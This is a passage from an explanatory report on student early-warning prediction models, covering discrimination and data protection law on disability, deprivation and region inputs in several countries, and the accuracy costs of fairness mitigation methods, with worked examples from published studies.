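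Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter, but their conclusion depends on how much help benefits different pupils, which nobody has measured. If help adds five points to the chances of anyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate, helping the 4,400 pupils on either list produces 220 more graduates. If help instead lets one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time do so, the individual list produces about 215 more graduates and the school list about 175. The school list might still do better if pupils who attend more and are less far behind respond better to help, which the team thinks plausible.

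Targeting schools also allows help that flagging individual pupils can't trigger, such as smaller classes. It works in Wisconsin because dropout there is concentrated, with five of more than 500 high schools producing a tenth of the state's dropouts. The main drawback is that it misses struggling pupils in good schools. School targeting left out one test pupil in ten even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The team warns against applying the results to places as different as New York City.

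A university's closest equivalent to those five schools is a course with a high failure rate, where it can give everyone extra teaching. Centennial's results also point to this option. The university has no equivalent in its students' home regions, because students from one deprived area may be spread over dozens of courses, with no shared environment that it can improve. If it phones everyone from the most deprived areas, it is using the deprivation band as a flag.

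Support offered to every student reaches everyone who needs it without labelling anyone. In the invented cohort, calling all 1,000 students keeps 31 of them enrolled, or one for every 32 calls. Calling only the students who are one assignment behind keeps one for every five calls. The number of calls needed rules out phoning everyone at most universities, but not offering everyone help that costs little per student, such as an automatic extension on the first assignment.

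Universities can offer support based on missed work or inactivity instead of where students live. Foster and Siddle (2019), in *The effectiveness of learning analytics for identifying at-risk students in higher education*, found that alerts for students with no recorded engagement were better than demographic data at identifying those who would not progress. Students from groups that universities are trying to recruit more of had 43% higher odds of an alert. If 10% of other students triggered one, about 14% of these students would, so they would get extra help without the university using data on their background.

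Da Silva and colleagues simulated a similar rule on OULAD, flagging anyone who had been inactive online for seven days. They assumed that a nudge lowers the risk of leaving, so the simulation was bound to show more students staying. But the gap between students with and without a declared disability changed by only about 0.05 percentage points. Using the same trigger for everyone is unlikely to close that gap by itself unless disabled students benefit more from the help.

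Many new students in Simpson's OU data withdrew before the first assignment, so triggers based on missed work come too late for them. An inactivity alert could flag some of them sooner, but only once the course website had opened.

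## When is using these inputs unlawful?

None of the countries covered here bans universities from using a disability flag, a deprivation band or a region code in an early-warning model. Whether a use is lawful depends mostly on what happens to the students the model flags and the students it misses. A model used only to offer extra help is much easier to defend than one used to limit what students may study.

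The main statute in England, Scotland and Wales is the *Equality Act 2010*, while Northern Ireland has its own equality laws. The Act lists nine protected characteristics, including disability, race, age and sex, but not deprivation or region.

| Input | Protected characteristic? | Sensitive health or ethnicity data? | Most likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability flag | Yes | Nearly always, as health data | Direct discrimination, if the flag costs the student something |
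| Deprivation band | No | Only if the university uses it to work out ethnicity or health | Indirect discrimination by race |
| Region code | No | Only if the university uses it to work out ethnicity | Indirect discrimination by race, including national origin |

Under section 91, in Part 6 of the Act, a university must not discriminate against students in how it teaches them or gives them access to "a benefit, facility or service", or by subjecting them to "any other detriment". A support call is a service, so students can complain if a model misses them as well as if it wrongly flags them.

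### Disability in British law

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An organisation can defend direct age discrimination if it has a good enough reason, but this defence does not apply to disability. The official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* say the rule also protects people wrongly thought to have the characteristic.

Under section 13(3), a university doesn't discriminate against a student who isn't disabled merely by treating disabled students better, so it could phone every student with a declared disability and nobody else. *Disability discrimination*, a guidance page from the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, confirms the rule.

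That protects a model in which declaring a disability raises a student's estimated risk and flagged students get a call. But declaring a disability can also lower the estimate. Suppose two students have missed the same assignments, and the model gives the one without a declared disability a 52% risk and the one with a declared disability 48%, because earlier disabled students had good support. If the cut-off for a call is 50%, the disabled student misses a call they would have got without the declaration. This looks like direct discrimination, and the university could not defend it by showing that the score was accurate.

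In a model built from many small decision trees, the disability flag can raise one disabled student's predicted risk and lower another's, so checking its average effect isn't enough. A university could score each disabled student's record twice, with the flag set to "yes" and to "no", and look for students who would get a call with "no" but not with "yes".

Leaving the disability field out of a model doesn't remove the risk. Under section 15, a university discriminates if it treats a disabled student unfavourably because of something that results from the disability, unless it can justify the treatment. Chronic pain, for example, may cause a student to log in rarely. If the model flags him for low activity and the university then refuses to let him take a full course load, the refusal results from his disability even though the model never used disability data. The university has a defence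 if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, but a declaration anywhere in its records would probably defeat that defence.

The courts have also looked beyond formal declarations of disability. In 2024 the High Court upheld a ruling that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety who died in 2018. The university had kept marking her on oral assessments that her condition made extremely difficult, and it argued that she had not completed its disability support process. An early-warning system could weaken such a defence, because a flag that nobody acted on is a dated record that the student was in trouble.

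Universities must also make reasonable adjustments where a practice puts disabled students at a substantial disadvantage. That might mean texting a deaf student instead of phoning, or agreeing in advance that a fortnight of inactivity won't trigger a warning for a student whose condition flares up. The university can't charge the student for the adjustment.

The yes/no disability flag is a poor match for the legal definition. The Act covers anyone who has, or has had, a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on daily life, whether or not they have declared it. For group comparisons under the Act, people share the characteristic only if they have the same disability, so an audit that pools all disabled students can miss the gap a court would look at. Suppose a model misses 8 of 40 failing students with dyslexia (20%) and 9 of 20 with depression (45%). The pooled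 rate is 17 of 60 (28%), which may be the same as the rate for everyone else.

Section 14 of the Equality Act 2010 would let a student claim direct discrimination based on a combination of two protected characteristics, such as being both disabled and from an ethnic minority, but it had not come into force by April 2026.

### Deprivation and region in British law

A student can't bring a discrimination claim just because a model marked her down for living in a poor area. She would need to show indirect discrimination, the British term for disparate impact. Section 19 has four parts:

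- the university applies the same practice to everyone;
- the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage;
- it puts the claimant at that disadvantage too;
- the university can't show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

The protected characteristic involved is usually ethnicity, for which home area can act as a proxy. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2022) describes an example from EHRC guidance in which an algorithm marks certain postcodes as having a greater risk of project failure. Those postcodes have more Bangladeshi and Pakistani residents, so using the algorithm may be indirect discrimination if its user cannot justify it.

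Region is also linked to national origins, which the Act includes in its definition of race. In 2001, in a case against the BBC, Scotland's highest civil court accepted that the English and the Scots have different national origins. A model that disadvantaged students with OULAD's code for Scotland would mostly affect Scots, though it would also affect English people living there.

A claim through disability would be harder. The English deprivation index includes poor health, but claimants would have to share the same disability, and a university would rarely have enough data to show that students with one condition are concentrated in the lowest bands.

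A claimant also has to identify the disadvantage. Suppose living in a deprived area makes a student more likely to be flagged. If flagged students get a helpful call, the groups concentrated in those areas gain from the input, and any disadvantage falls on struggling students elsewhere, who are more likely to be missed. If an adviser instead suggests an easier degree to flagged students, the disadvantage falls on the students in deprived areas. The same model could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how the university responds to a flag.

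Students claiming indirect discrimination don't have to explain how the model produces the disadvantage. In a 2017 judgment available from The National Archives, the Supreme Court considered a Home Office promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court ruled that statistics showing the gap could be enough, and that the claimants did not have to prove its cause. This matters for models that even their developers find hard to interpret. Under section 136, once the facts suggest discrimination, the university has to show that there was none.

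Since 1 January 2024, a person outside the protected group can also claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage (section 19A). The rule follows a 2015 case at the EU's Court of Justice. An electricity company in Bulgaria had put meters six or seven metres up on pylons in a mostly Roma district, where customers couldn't easily read them, and a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained. The rule is especially relevant to area-based inputs, because a White student and a Bangladeshi student on the same street get the same deprivation band.

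Most cases will depend on whether the university can justify the practice as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Aberystwyth University's *What is discrimination?* gives maintaining academic standards and protecting students' welfare as examples of legitimate aims. "Proportionate" means appropriate and necessary, though the practice doesn't have to be the only way of achieving the aim. The university can consider cost, but the expense of a less discriminatory approach can't justify the practice on its own.

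The accuracy experiments therefore also matter in law. If a model predicts just as well without the deprivation band, as most of the models tested did once they had marks and activity data, a university will struggle to show that the band is necessary. Its argument is stronger at enrolment, before those data exist, but there is little evidence to support it.

### Duties on public bodies

The public sector equality duty applies earlier than the rules above, which let students bring claims after the event. Under section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, public bodies, including universities, must have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. According to the Act's official notes, complying may mean treating some people more favourably, where the Act allows it.

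*The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (EHRC, 2024) advises public bodies to consider the equality effects of processing data on protected characteristics before deciding to process it, and to monitor the actual effects regularly. The advice covers proxies such as postcodes. The public body remains responsible even if a contractor runs the system, so a university that buys its model can't leave the audit to the vendor.

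A lack of data doesn't excuse a public authority from the public sector equality duty either. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done all they reasonably could to meet the duty when they trialled facial recognition, because they had failed to recognise the risk of bias by sex or race. An EHRC solicitor concluded from the case, in 2025 slides for the Discrimination Law Association, that public authorities can't rely on missing evidence to satisfy the duty. A university that has never compared its model's miss rates for disabled and non-disabled students is in a weak position, even if no gap exists.

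Under a separate duty in section 1 of the *Equality Act 2010*, certain authorities must have due regard, when making strategic decisions, to reducing the unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has been in force in Scotland since 1 April 2018 and in Wales since 31 March 2021. The authorities include ministers, councils and health boards, but no universities. Section 3 also rules out private-law claims over a breach.

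The socio-economic duty was still not in force in England on 22 October 2026, according to Firth (2026), in *Labour has a chance to make the socio-economic duty mean something*, an article for the campaign group Just Fair. The equalities minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament in December 2025 that officials were drafting guidance, and in April 2026 another minister, Baroness Smith, repeated the promise to bring the duty into force. In September the Office for Equality and Opportunity announced a new Class Unit, with the duty among its early priorities (*Time to end class squeamishness*, 2026). Even once in force, the duty would not bind English universities unless ministers added them to the list of bodies it covers.

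A university could adopt the duty voluntarily, as Merseyside Fire and Rescue Service did in 2021. Firth reports that the service noticed that poorer applicants were less likely to have the driving licence it required. It dropped the requirement and offered driving licence bursaries to successful applicants from 20 deprived areas. In 2022 the change brought 195 extra applications, 48% of them from the most deprived tenth of areas. The service used area deprivation to widen access to the job, and the only disadvantage to applicants from better-off areas was that they were not offered a bursary.

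### Data protection

Loughborough University's *How do the protected characteristics of the Equality Act compare* notes that the characteristics protected by discrimination law only partly match the "special categories" of data, such as health and ethnic origin, that get extra protection under data protection law. The EHRC's 2024 guidance treats disability as special category data insofar as it is relevant to a person's health, which covers nearly every disability that students declare. The deprivation band and region code are ordinary personal data, but if a university uses a postcode to deduce ethnicity, the EHRC says this will in most cases count as processing special category data.

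Proxies for disability need the same care. The EHRC's examples include special educational needs status and receipt of certain benefits. The finance data that the Open University planned to add to its model would also be a proxy if it recorded disability funding.

To use special category data, a university needs both an ordinary legal basis and a further condition. One such condition, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018, allows organisations to use health and ethnicity data to monitor equality between groups, but excludes processing for "measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject". A university can therefore rely on it to audit how often a model misses disabled students compared with others, but needs another condition, such as explicit consent, to put the disability flag into the model that decides whom to call.

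Whether the use is lawful can also depend on how the university collected the data. The EHRC tells public bodies not to use information for other purposes if people provided it only for monitoring. Students who fill in an equality monitoring form have not agreed to the university using their answers to calculate a risk score.

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which the law firm Magrath lists as in force from 5 February 2026, changed the rules on automated decisions. Mishcon de Reya (2026), another law firm, sums up the change as a move from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…". Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell the person, let them put their case, and provide a human review on request.

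Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the relaxed rules on automated decisions don't apply when special category data is involved. A university that automatically withdrew inactive students from their courses could use clicks and deprivation bands under the relaxed rules. If it also used the disability flag, the stricter rules would apply, and it would usually need the student's explicit consent or a specific legal authority.

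Most early-warning systems fall outside these rules, because a tutor decides whom to contact and a phone call is unlikely to count as a significant decision. But the tutor has to make a real choice, because there is no meaningful human involvement if staff approve every item on a list without looking at it.

### A university asked to justify its flags

Suppose a university's model uses the deprivation band and disability flag, along with marks and activity. The university has 1,000 students, 150 of them Bangladeshi or Pakistani, and 300 students fail or leave. A student complains, and the university compares the model with a version trained without the band:

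| | With the band | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Bangladeshi and Pakistani students | 24 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| False alarms, other students | 72 of 600 | 78 of 600 |
| Misses, Bangladeshi and Pakistani students | 12 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Misses, other students | 75 of 250 | 75 of 250 |

If flagged students only get a phone call, the university has a good case for keeping the band. Its aim is to stop students failing, and with the band the model finds three more students who would fail. Each of the nine extra false alarms among Bangladeshi and Pakistani students takes only a few minutes of a student's time. A student from another group might object that the model misses 30% of failing students in her group and only 24% of failing Bangladeshi and Pakistani students. But dropping the band would not help the model find any more failing students in her group, so it is hard to see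 what less discriminatory alternative she could suggest.

A university might also require flagged students to take a reduced course load. Protecting students from overload is a legitimate aim, but the university would have to show that the limit works and that it needs the band to apply it. Using the band identifies 213 failing students instead of 210, but wrongly restricts nine more Bangladeshi and Pakistani students and six fewer others. A court could easily decide that the model without the band achieves the aim nearly as well with less discrimination.

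If the university uses the disability flag to help decide who gets a call, section 13(3) protects it from complaints by students who aren't disabled, provided that no disabled student loses a call because of the flag. Using the flag to help decide who must take a reduced course load is very probably unlawful, however much accuracy it adds. If a student would have kept a full load but for declaring a disability, that is direct discrimination, which the university isn't allowed to justify. Removing the flag would still leave the university open to section 15 claims from students whose conditions reduced their activity. It could try to justify their treatment, but it would also have to consider adjustments, such as letting an adviser lift the restriction after talking to the student.

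The strongest evidence would be documents written before the complaint: an assessment of the likely effects on each group, the comparison above, and a yearly update. Shakespeare Martineau, a law firm that advises universities, sees a growing expectation that equality decisions will be based on evidence and carefully documented. Its comments concern a 2026 EHRC code on services and public functions, and higher education comes under a different part of the Act, but the justification test is the same. A university that ran the comparison only after a student complained might still win on justification, but it would struggle to show that it had met the equality duty.

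### European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, Annex III lists systems that:

- decide admission or assign people to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

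The list doesn't name early-warning models. A system like Navigate's Major Explorer, which advisers used to compare a student's risk across subjects, comes close to the second and third items. A model that predicts whether a student will submit next week's assignment is a less clear case. It predicts behaviour instead of evaluating what the student has learnt, but it arguably steers their learning if a flag sends them to remedial work.

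The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work for a human decision, but never systems that profile people. Estimating a student's chance of failing from personal data is profiling, so early-warning models don't qualify for the exemption. Their classification therefore depends on whether the list covers them.

Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A university that builds its own high-risk model counts as the provider, so under these conditions it could use declared disability to check the cases the model misses. The article does not permit using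 declared disability for prediction. Deprivation bands and region codes are not special category data, so the ordinary data protection rules apply.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and include emotion recognition in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date when duties for high-risk systems in education would start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. The current consolidated text gives the date that applies.

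Older EU law already applies. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A risk score that advisers nearly always follow could also count as an automated decision. British courts may consider the ruling but aren't bound by it.

Using student data can lead to discrimination even when the data seem neutral. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a risk score to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. Ethnicity was not an input, but younger students, those on vocational courses and those living near their parents scored higher, and the agency checked students with a migration background far more often than others. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

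### United States

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which applies to institutions that receive federal money, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 both cover disability at American universities. Amendments to the 1990 Act in 2008 expressly ruled out claims of discrimination for not being disabled, much like section 13(3) in Britain. A university can therefore direct extra help to disabled students.

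The section 504 regulations also generally bar universities from asking applicants whether they have a disability. Most universities learn of a disability only when a student asks for support after admission, so an American model that makes predictions at enrolment would usually have no disability data.

Poverty and region are not protected characteristics, so a challenge to those inputs would usually rest on race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race discrimination by institutions that receive federal money. Federal regulations under it have long covered practices with a discriminatory effect, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the federal agencies.

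On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to work towards removing them. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its own Title VI regulations. The repeal did not change the Education Department's separate regulation, but that regulation gives students little protection because only the department can enforce it, and the order tells it to make such cases a low priority. A university whose model uses postcodes, and as a result flags or misses students unequally by race, now faces little federal legal risk unless someone can show that it intended the disparity.

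Disability is better protected, because part of the rule against discriminatory effects is in the statute itself, which only Congress can change. Appeal courts disagree about whether private parties can sue over unintended effects. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2019 that section 504 does not cover them. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed blind students to sue a Los Angeles college district over the effects of inaccessible materials.

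### Australia and Canada

Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in education and allows special measures that benefit disabled people. Federal law does not protect students from discrimination based on income or home area, so the main legal risk with a deprivation or remoteness input is its link with race, which the Racial Discrimination Act 1975 covers. That link could be strong for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students in remote areas. Since January 2024, Australian universities have also had to maintain a policy on how they identify and support students at risk of failing. This duty encourages early warning but doesn't require universities to use background data.

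In Canada, provincial human rights laws cover most universities and colleges. Ontario's Human Rights Code, which applies to Centennial College, bans discrimination in education on the basis of disability, but not poverty. It also allows special programmes to relieve "hardship or economic disadvantage", so a college could offer extra help to poorer students without breaching the Code. By contrast, Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms bans discrimination based on "social condition", which courts have applied to people on low incomes. If a Quebec student's score limited her choices because she lived in a poor area, she might have a claim without proving any link to ethnicity.

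## Which methods reduce the disparities, and at what cost?

When an audit finds a gap between groups, a university can change the records its model learns from, the model itself or the scores it produces. These changes are called mitigations. If a vendor built the model, the university can usually change only the scores. Most of the methods below can narrow the gap they target, but often by moving errors from one group to another. Many also suit decisions such as lending, where everyone wants the good prediction ("will repay"). In an early-warning model, the good prediction is "will pass", but students who get it don't get a phone call offering support.

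### Changing the data or the model

| Method | What changes | Must the university know each new student's group? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The model loses the field | No |
| Reweighing | Some past students count for more than others in training | Only if the field is also an input |
| Disparate impact remover | Other inputs, such as clicks, shift until the groups look alike | Yes |
| Oversampling | The training data gain extra copies of some past students | Only if the field is also an input |
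| Separate models | Each group has its own model | Yes |

Suppression means deleting the column and retraining the model. On OULAD, this left much of the difference between groups in place. It can also change who gets help. If students from deprived areas fail more often than others with the same marks and clicks, a model that uses the deprivation band predicts higher risks for them. Deleting the band lowers their predicted risks and raises everyone else's, so the model raises fewer false alarms among deprived students but misses more of the deprived students who fail.

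Reweighing keeps every record but changes how much each one counts. Suppose 1,000 of a university's past students came from deprived areas and 50% of them failed, while 35% of the other 2,000 did. Altogether 1,200 of the 3,000 failed, or 40%. If failure had nothing to do with deprivation, 40% of each group would have failed. Each record's weight compares that imaginary university with the real one:

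weight = number of such students if failure were unrelated to deprivation ÷ actual number

| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, failed | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| Deprived, passed | 500 | 600 | 1.20 |
| Others, failed | 700 | 800 | 1.14 |
| Others, passed | 1,300 | 1,200 | 0.92 |

After weighting, the 500 deprived students who failed count as 400 and the 500 who passed count as 600, so the deprived group appears to have a failure rate of 40%, the same as the other group. A model whose only input was the deprivation band would then predict a 40% risk for everyone, which is 10 points too low for deprived students and 5 points too high for the rest.

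A model that also uses marks and clicks can still tell students apart, but the weights shift its estimates in the same direction. If the band is an input, the weights multiply a deprived student's odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) by 0.80 ÷ 1.20, or two-thirds. A true risk of 60% means odds of 1.5, which become 1, so the model reports 50%. For other students the multiplier is about 1.24, which turns a true risk of 45% into about 50%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model therefore flags deprived students for a call only when their true risk reaches 60%, but flags other students from about 45%. If 100 deprived students have true risks between 50% and 60%, with an average of 55%, they all lose their flags, which removes 45 false alarms but leaves 55 students who will fail without a call.

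Using weights to flag fewer deprived students could be worthwhile if flags did harm, or if deprived students had worse results only because markers treated them unfairly. But if a flag leads to a useful phone call, these weights withdraw help from students who were more likely than not to fail. The university could instead weight in the other direction, for instance by counting each deprived student who failed as two students. That doubles the group's predicted odds of failing, so with a 50% cut-off, a true risk of 33% would be enough for a flag. The model would flag more of the deprived students who go on to fail, but also more of those who don't. The university could get the same result more simply by setting a lower cut-off for the group.

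The disparate impact remover changes the other inputs according to each student's rank within their group. Suppose the middle student from a deprived area has 800 clicks and the middle student from elsewhere has 1,200. The method gives both the same value, perhaps 1,000, and does the same at every other rank, so that clicks no longer reveal who comes from a deprived area. This makes sense if clicks understate deprived students' work, as they can when a student shares a computer. But if deprived students really have studied less, the method hides a sign that they may be at risk.

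Opoku and colleagues tested four methods on their OULAD sample and reported the gaps in false-alarm rates between groups. The methods were suppression, reweighing, the disparate impact remover and calibrated equalised odds, which adjusts the scores of a finished model. The remover narrowed the gaps by gender, age and declared disability, and suppression worked best for deprivation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passing and failing students classified correctly, stayed near 0.78 with most methods. Calibrated equalised odds gave lower accuracy and larger gaps for age, deprivation and disability. In its usual form, it replaces the predicted risks of some randomly chosen students in one group with the group's average, which unavoidably loses some accuracy.

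These results are hard to rely on. The paper shows the gaps only in charts. It describes suppression favourably for narrowing the deprivation gap, but later lists it among the methods that may bring significant trade-offs. It also describes the remover first as a change to the inputs and then as a change to the model's outputs. The error rates of the unadjusted logistic regression imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, but the comparison of methods gives 0.78.

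Opoku's team did not report miss rates by group, and balanced accuracy can't replace them. If a method raised the miss rate by 10 points for disabled students, about a tenth of the sample, and changed nothing for anyone else, the overall miss rate would rise by about one point and balanced accuracy would fall by about half a point, which is too little to see on a chart.

Reweighing may also fail to close the gap it targets. According to Hounzinhin and colleagues, Dang's team tried reweighing on models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions, along with a training method that penalises a model for revealing a pupil's group. The models' socio-economic bias persisted with both methods.

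Bayer's team gained nothing from separate models for each group at the Open University, and such models also become impractical when groups overlap. Covering every combination of deprivation band, region and disability status would take 260 models, each trained on an average of about 125 OULAD registrations.

### Copying the records of under-represented students

Oversampling is based on the idea that a model learns too little about kinds of student who are rare in its training data. Analysts copy randomly chosen records of those students until the groups are closer in size. Copying a record once has the same effect as doubling its weight.

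Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tested a model without background data on 191 undergraduates taking a linear algebra course at a large European university. The model used activity on the course website to predict who would fail the final exam, and 42% of the students failed. Among the students who failed, the model missed 56% of the women and 43% of the men, and 58% of those with a foreign school diploma and 42% of those with a domestic one.

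| How the team chose records to copy | Gap in miss rates by gender | Gap in miss rates by country of diploma |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 13 points | 16 points |
| By gender | 7 points | 26 points |
| By gender and country together | 2 points | 2 points |
| By study behaviour | 1 point | 9 points |

Copying records by gender alone roughly halved the gender gap but made the other gap much worse. A university that balanced its records by disability could likewise worsen the deprivation gap, and might not notice unless it checked both.

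Copying student records by study behaviour needs no background data. The team grouped students into five profiles based on how regularly they worked, how much effort they put in and how well they judged their own progress, then made extra copies of the records of students with the rarer profiles. This could help disabled students who have not declared a disability, although a university can't check whether it does. The method narrowed the difference in false alarms by country from 5 points to 1, but widened the difference between men and women.

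The team's other dataset came from pupils at two North American middle schools who played a science game. It had almost equal numbers of boys and girls, yet the model missed 70% of struggling boys and 53% of struggling girls, so unequal numbers can't explain every gap. Copying records by gender, school and result together cut the gender gap from 17 points to 8 and the gap between schools from 16 to 5.

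The sample is very small. About 80 of the 191 undergraduates failed, and about 28 of those were women if women failed at the same rate as men. A 13-point gap then amounts to fewer than four women, and the margin of error on the women's miss rate is about 19 points either way. Cock and colleagues also tried several ways of copying for each grouping and reported the one with the smallest gaps, so the results look better than a university should expect on new students.

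Copying also adds no new information. In a cohort of 1,000 with 98 disabled students, balancing the two groups would mean including each disabled student about nine times, and the model could learn one student's habits as if they were typical of disabled students. Cock's team tried to avoid this by not copying the smallest group when it had fewer than ten members.

### The price of equal average predictions

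Some mitigations aim to give two groups the same average prediction. Hounzinhin and colleagues proved how much accuracy this must cost when the model can't use group membership itself. They measure accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and results. The smallest possible increase is

extra error = p₀ × p₁ × Δ² ÷ R²

- p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the students.
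- Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions in the most accurate model.
- R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's inputs explain. At 0 the inputs reveal nothing about who belongs to which group, and at 1 they reveal it completely.

They applied this to 27,814 students in OULAD, predicting each student's running average mark, on a scale from 0 to 1, one week ahead. Students with a declared disability make up 9.8% of the sample, and for disability Δ is 0.029 (about 3 marks out of 100) and R² is 0.004. Women make up 48.7%, and for gender Δ is 0.024 and R² is 0.060.

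- Disability: 0.902 × 0.098 × 0.029² ÷ 0.004 ≈ 0.019
- Gender: 0.513 × 0.487 × 0.024² ÷ 0.060 ≈ 0.0024

The gaps are similar in size, but removing the disability gap adds about eight times as much error. The unaltered model's error was only 0.003, so adding 0.019 raises the typical error in a predicted mark from about 5.5 to about 15.

Closing the gap requires large changes to predictions because the inputs are such weak indicators of who is disabled. A model without the disability flag can raise disabled students' average prediction only by raising predictions for everyone whose record looks slightly like theirs and lowering them for everyone else. Closing an average gap of 3 marks this way changes a typical student's prediction by about 14 marks.

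A model that had the disability flag could close the same gap by adding 2.6 marks to each disabled student's prediction and subtracting 0.3 from everyone else's. R² would then be 1 and the loss of accuracy about 0.00007, some 250 times smaller. A university that bars the flag from its model but requires equal average predictions therefore loses far more accuracy than it would by using the flag.

Equivalently, the accuracy lost by removing a gap is the variance of the predictions multiplied by the square of their correlation with the score that best identifies the group. That correlation is 0.77 for disability and 0.27 for gender, and the squares are 59% and 7%. Giving every student the same predicted mark would lose the whole variance, so removing the disability gap loses 59% as much accuracy as that. Halving the gap loses only a quarter as much as removing it.

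For deprivation, the team compared students from the most deprived 30% of areas with the rest. They found the single pattern in the inputs that best separates the two groups, removed it from the model, and measured the error.

| Group difference removed | Error before | Error after | Typical error in marks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | 0.0030 | 0.0278 | 17 |
| Declared disability | 0.0030 | 0.0223 | 15 |
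| Gender | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 7 |

This differs slightly from the operation in the formula, which equalises the averages with the smallest possible increase. Even so, the increases for disability and gender are close to the 0.019 and 0.0024 calculated above. Deprivation had the largest increase.

Students from the more deprived areas finished with marks that were on average 4.8 points lower out of 100. The unaltered model predicted a gap of 4.7 points. A version altered to remove the group difference predicted almost no gap, so it overestimated deprived students' marks on average. A tutor who used this version's predictions to phone the students with the lowest predicted marks would reach fewer of the deprived students who needed a call.

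These errors look worse than they would in many real uses because a running average hardly moves in weeks without a new mark, so the unaltered model is almost always right in those weeks. Across all weeks, removing four patterns raised the error to about 11 times the original for deprivation and nearly 9 times for disability. In the 15% of weeks when a new mark arrived, the ratios were about 1.7 and 1.5. The team did not calculate how much accuracy is lost when predicting whether a student passes the course, so the figures can't be converted into misses and false alarms.

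Their test on school mathematics questions comes closer to a yes/no prediction. The model predicted whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly, with an AUC of 0.719, and the test compared pupils who were eligible for financial support with those who were not. Erasing the group difference from the model's internal record of each pupil left 61% of the predicted gap in place. The model's inputs also included the skill tested by the next question, and the two groups were tested on different skills. Correcting the final predictions removed nearly all of the gap but lowered the AUC to about 0.64, a loss of about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

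Before changing anything, a university can estimate how much accuracy a correction would lose, using one model that predicts results and another that predicts group membership. Hounzinhin's team recommends making the estimate on records not used to fit either model, then testing it on a third set. Without these checks, a correction can make predictions much worse. For pupils from schools that were new to the models, group membership was almost impossible to predict, and in one test the correction raised the squared error by 0.26. That increase alone is larger than the total error of 0.25 for a model that gives every answer a 50% chance of being right.

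The team prefers to leave predictions accurate and change how much help each group gets. They prove that if help works equally well for both groups, a tutor with a fixed amount of it can't narrow the predicted gap in a single step without lowering one group's predicted knowledge, which is called levelling down. In their simulated classes, an automated tutor with this limit narrowed the gap partly by making the group ahead worse off. With 9–14% more help and a rule that neither group's average could fall, it narrowed the gap while both groups gained. Simply giving extra help to the group behind did as well or better. The team wrote the simulator themselves, so the exact figures mean little for a real university.

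### When a university can adjust only the scores

Many universities buy their early-warning systems under contracts that prevent them from seeing how the model works. *Fairness Theatre* tested what a college in that position could do. The researchers took 168,550 first-semester records from an Ontario college and built their own version of the type of model it had bought. They applied six published mitigation methods to the model's scores for 42,138 students it had not been trained on. None of the methods involved inspecting or retraining the model, though one used the college's own student data to build a stand-in for it.

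The version may not match the live system for individual students. The team compared groups by age, gender and residency (domestic or international), but not by disability or deprivation. Funding data were too coarse to use, and only 47% of students had a record of whether they were the first in their family to go to college.

The team counts predicted success as the positive outcome. Converted into misses and false alarms, their results by residency are:

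| Method | Misses, domestic | Misses, international | False alarms, domestic | False alarms, international | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% | 24% | 8% |
| GetFair (one new cut-off for everyone) | 50% | 56% | 5% | 2% | 21% | 8% |
| Decoupled classifiers (rescale scores by group) | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% | 24% | 8% |
| Reject option (changes borderline predictions by group) | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% | 29% | 8% |
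| Bias scores (reverse selected predictions) | 44% | 55% | 8% | 2% | 24% | 9% |
| Bias mitigation (replaces selected predictions) | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% | 24% | 4% |
| Conformal prediction (a cut-off for each group) | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% | 53% | 56% |

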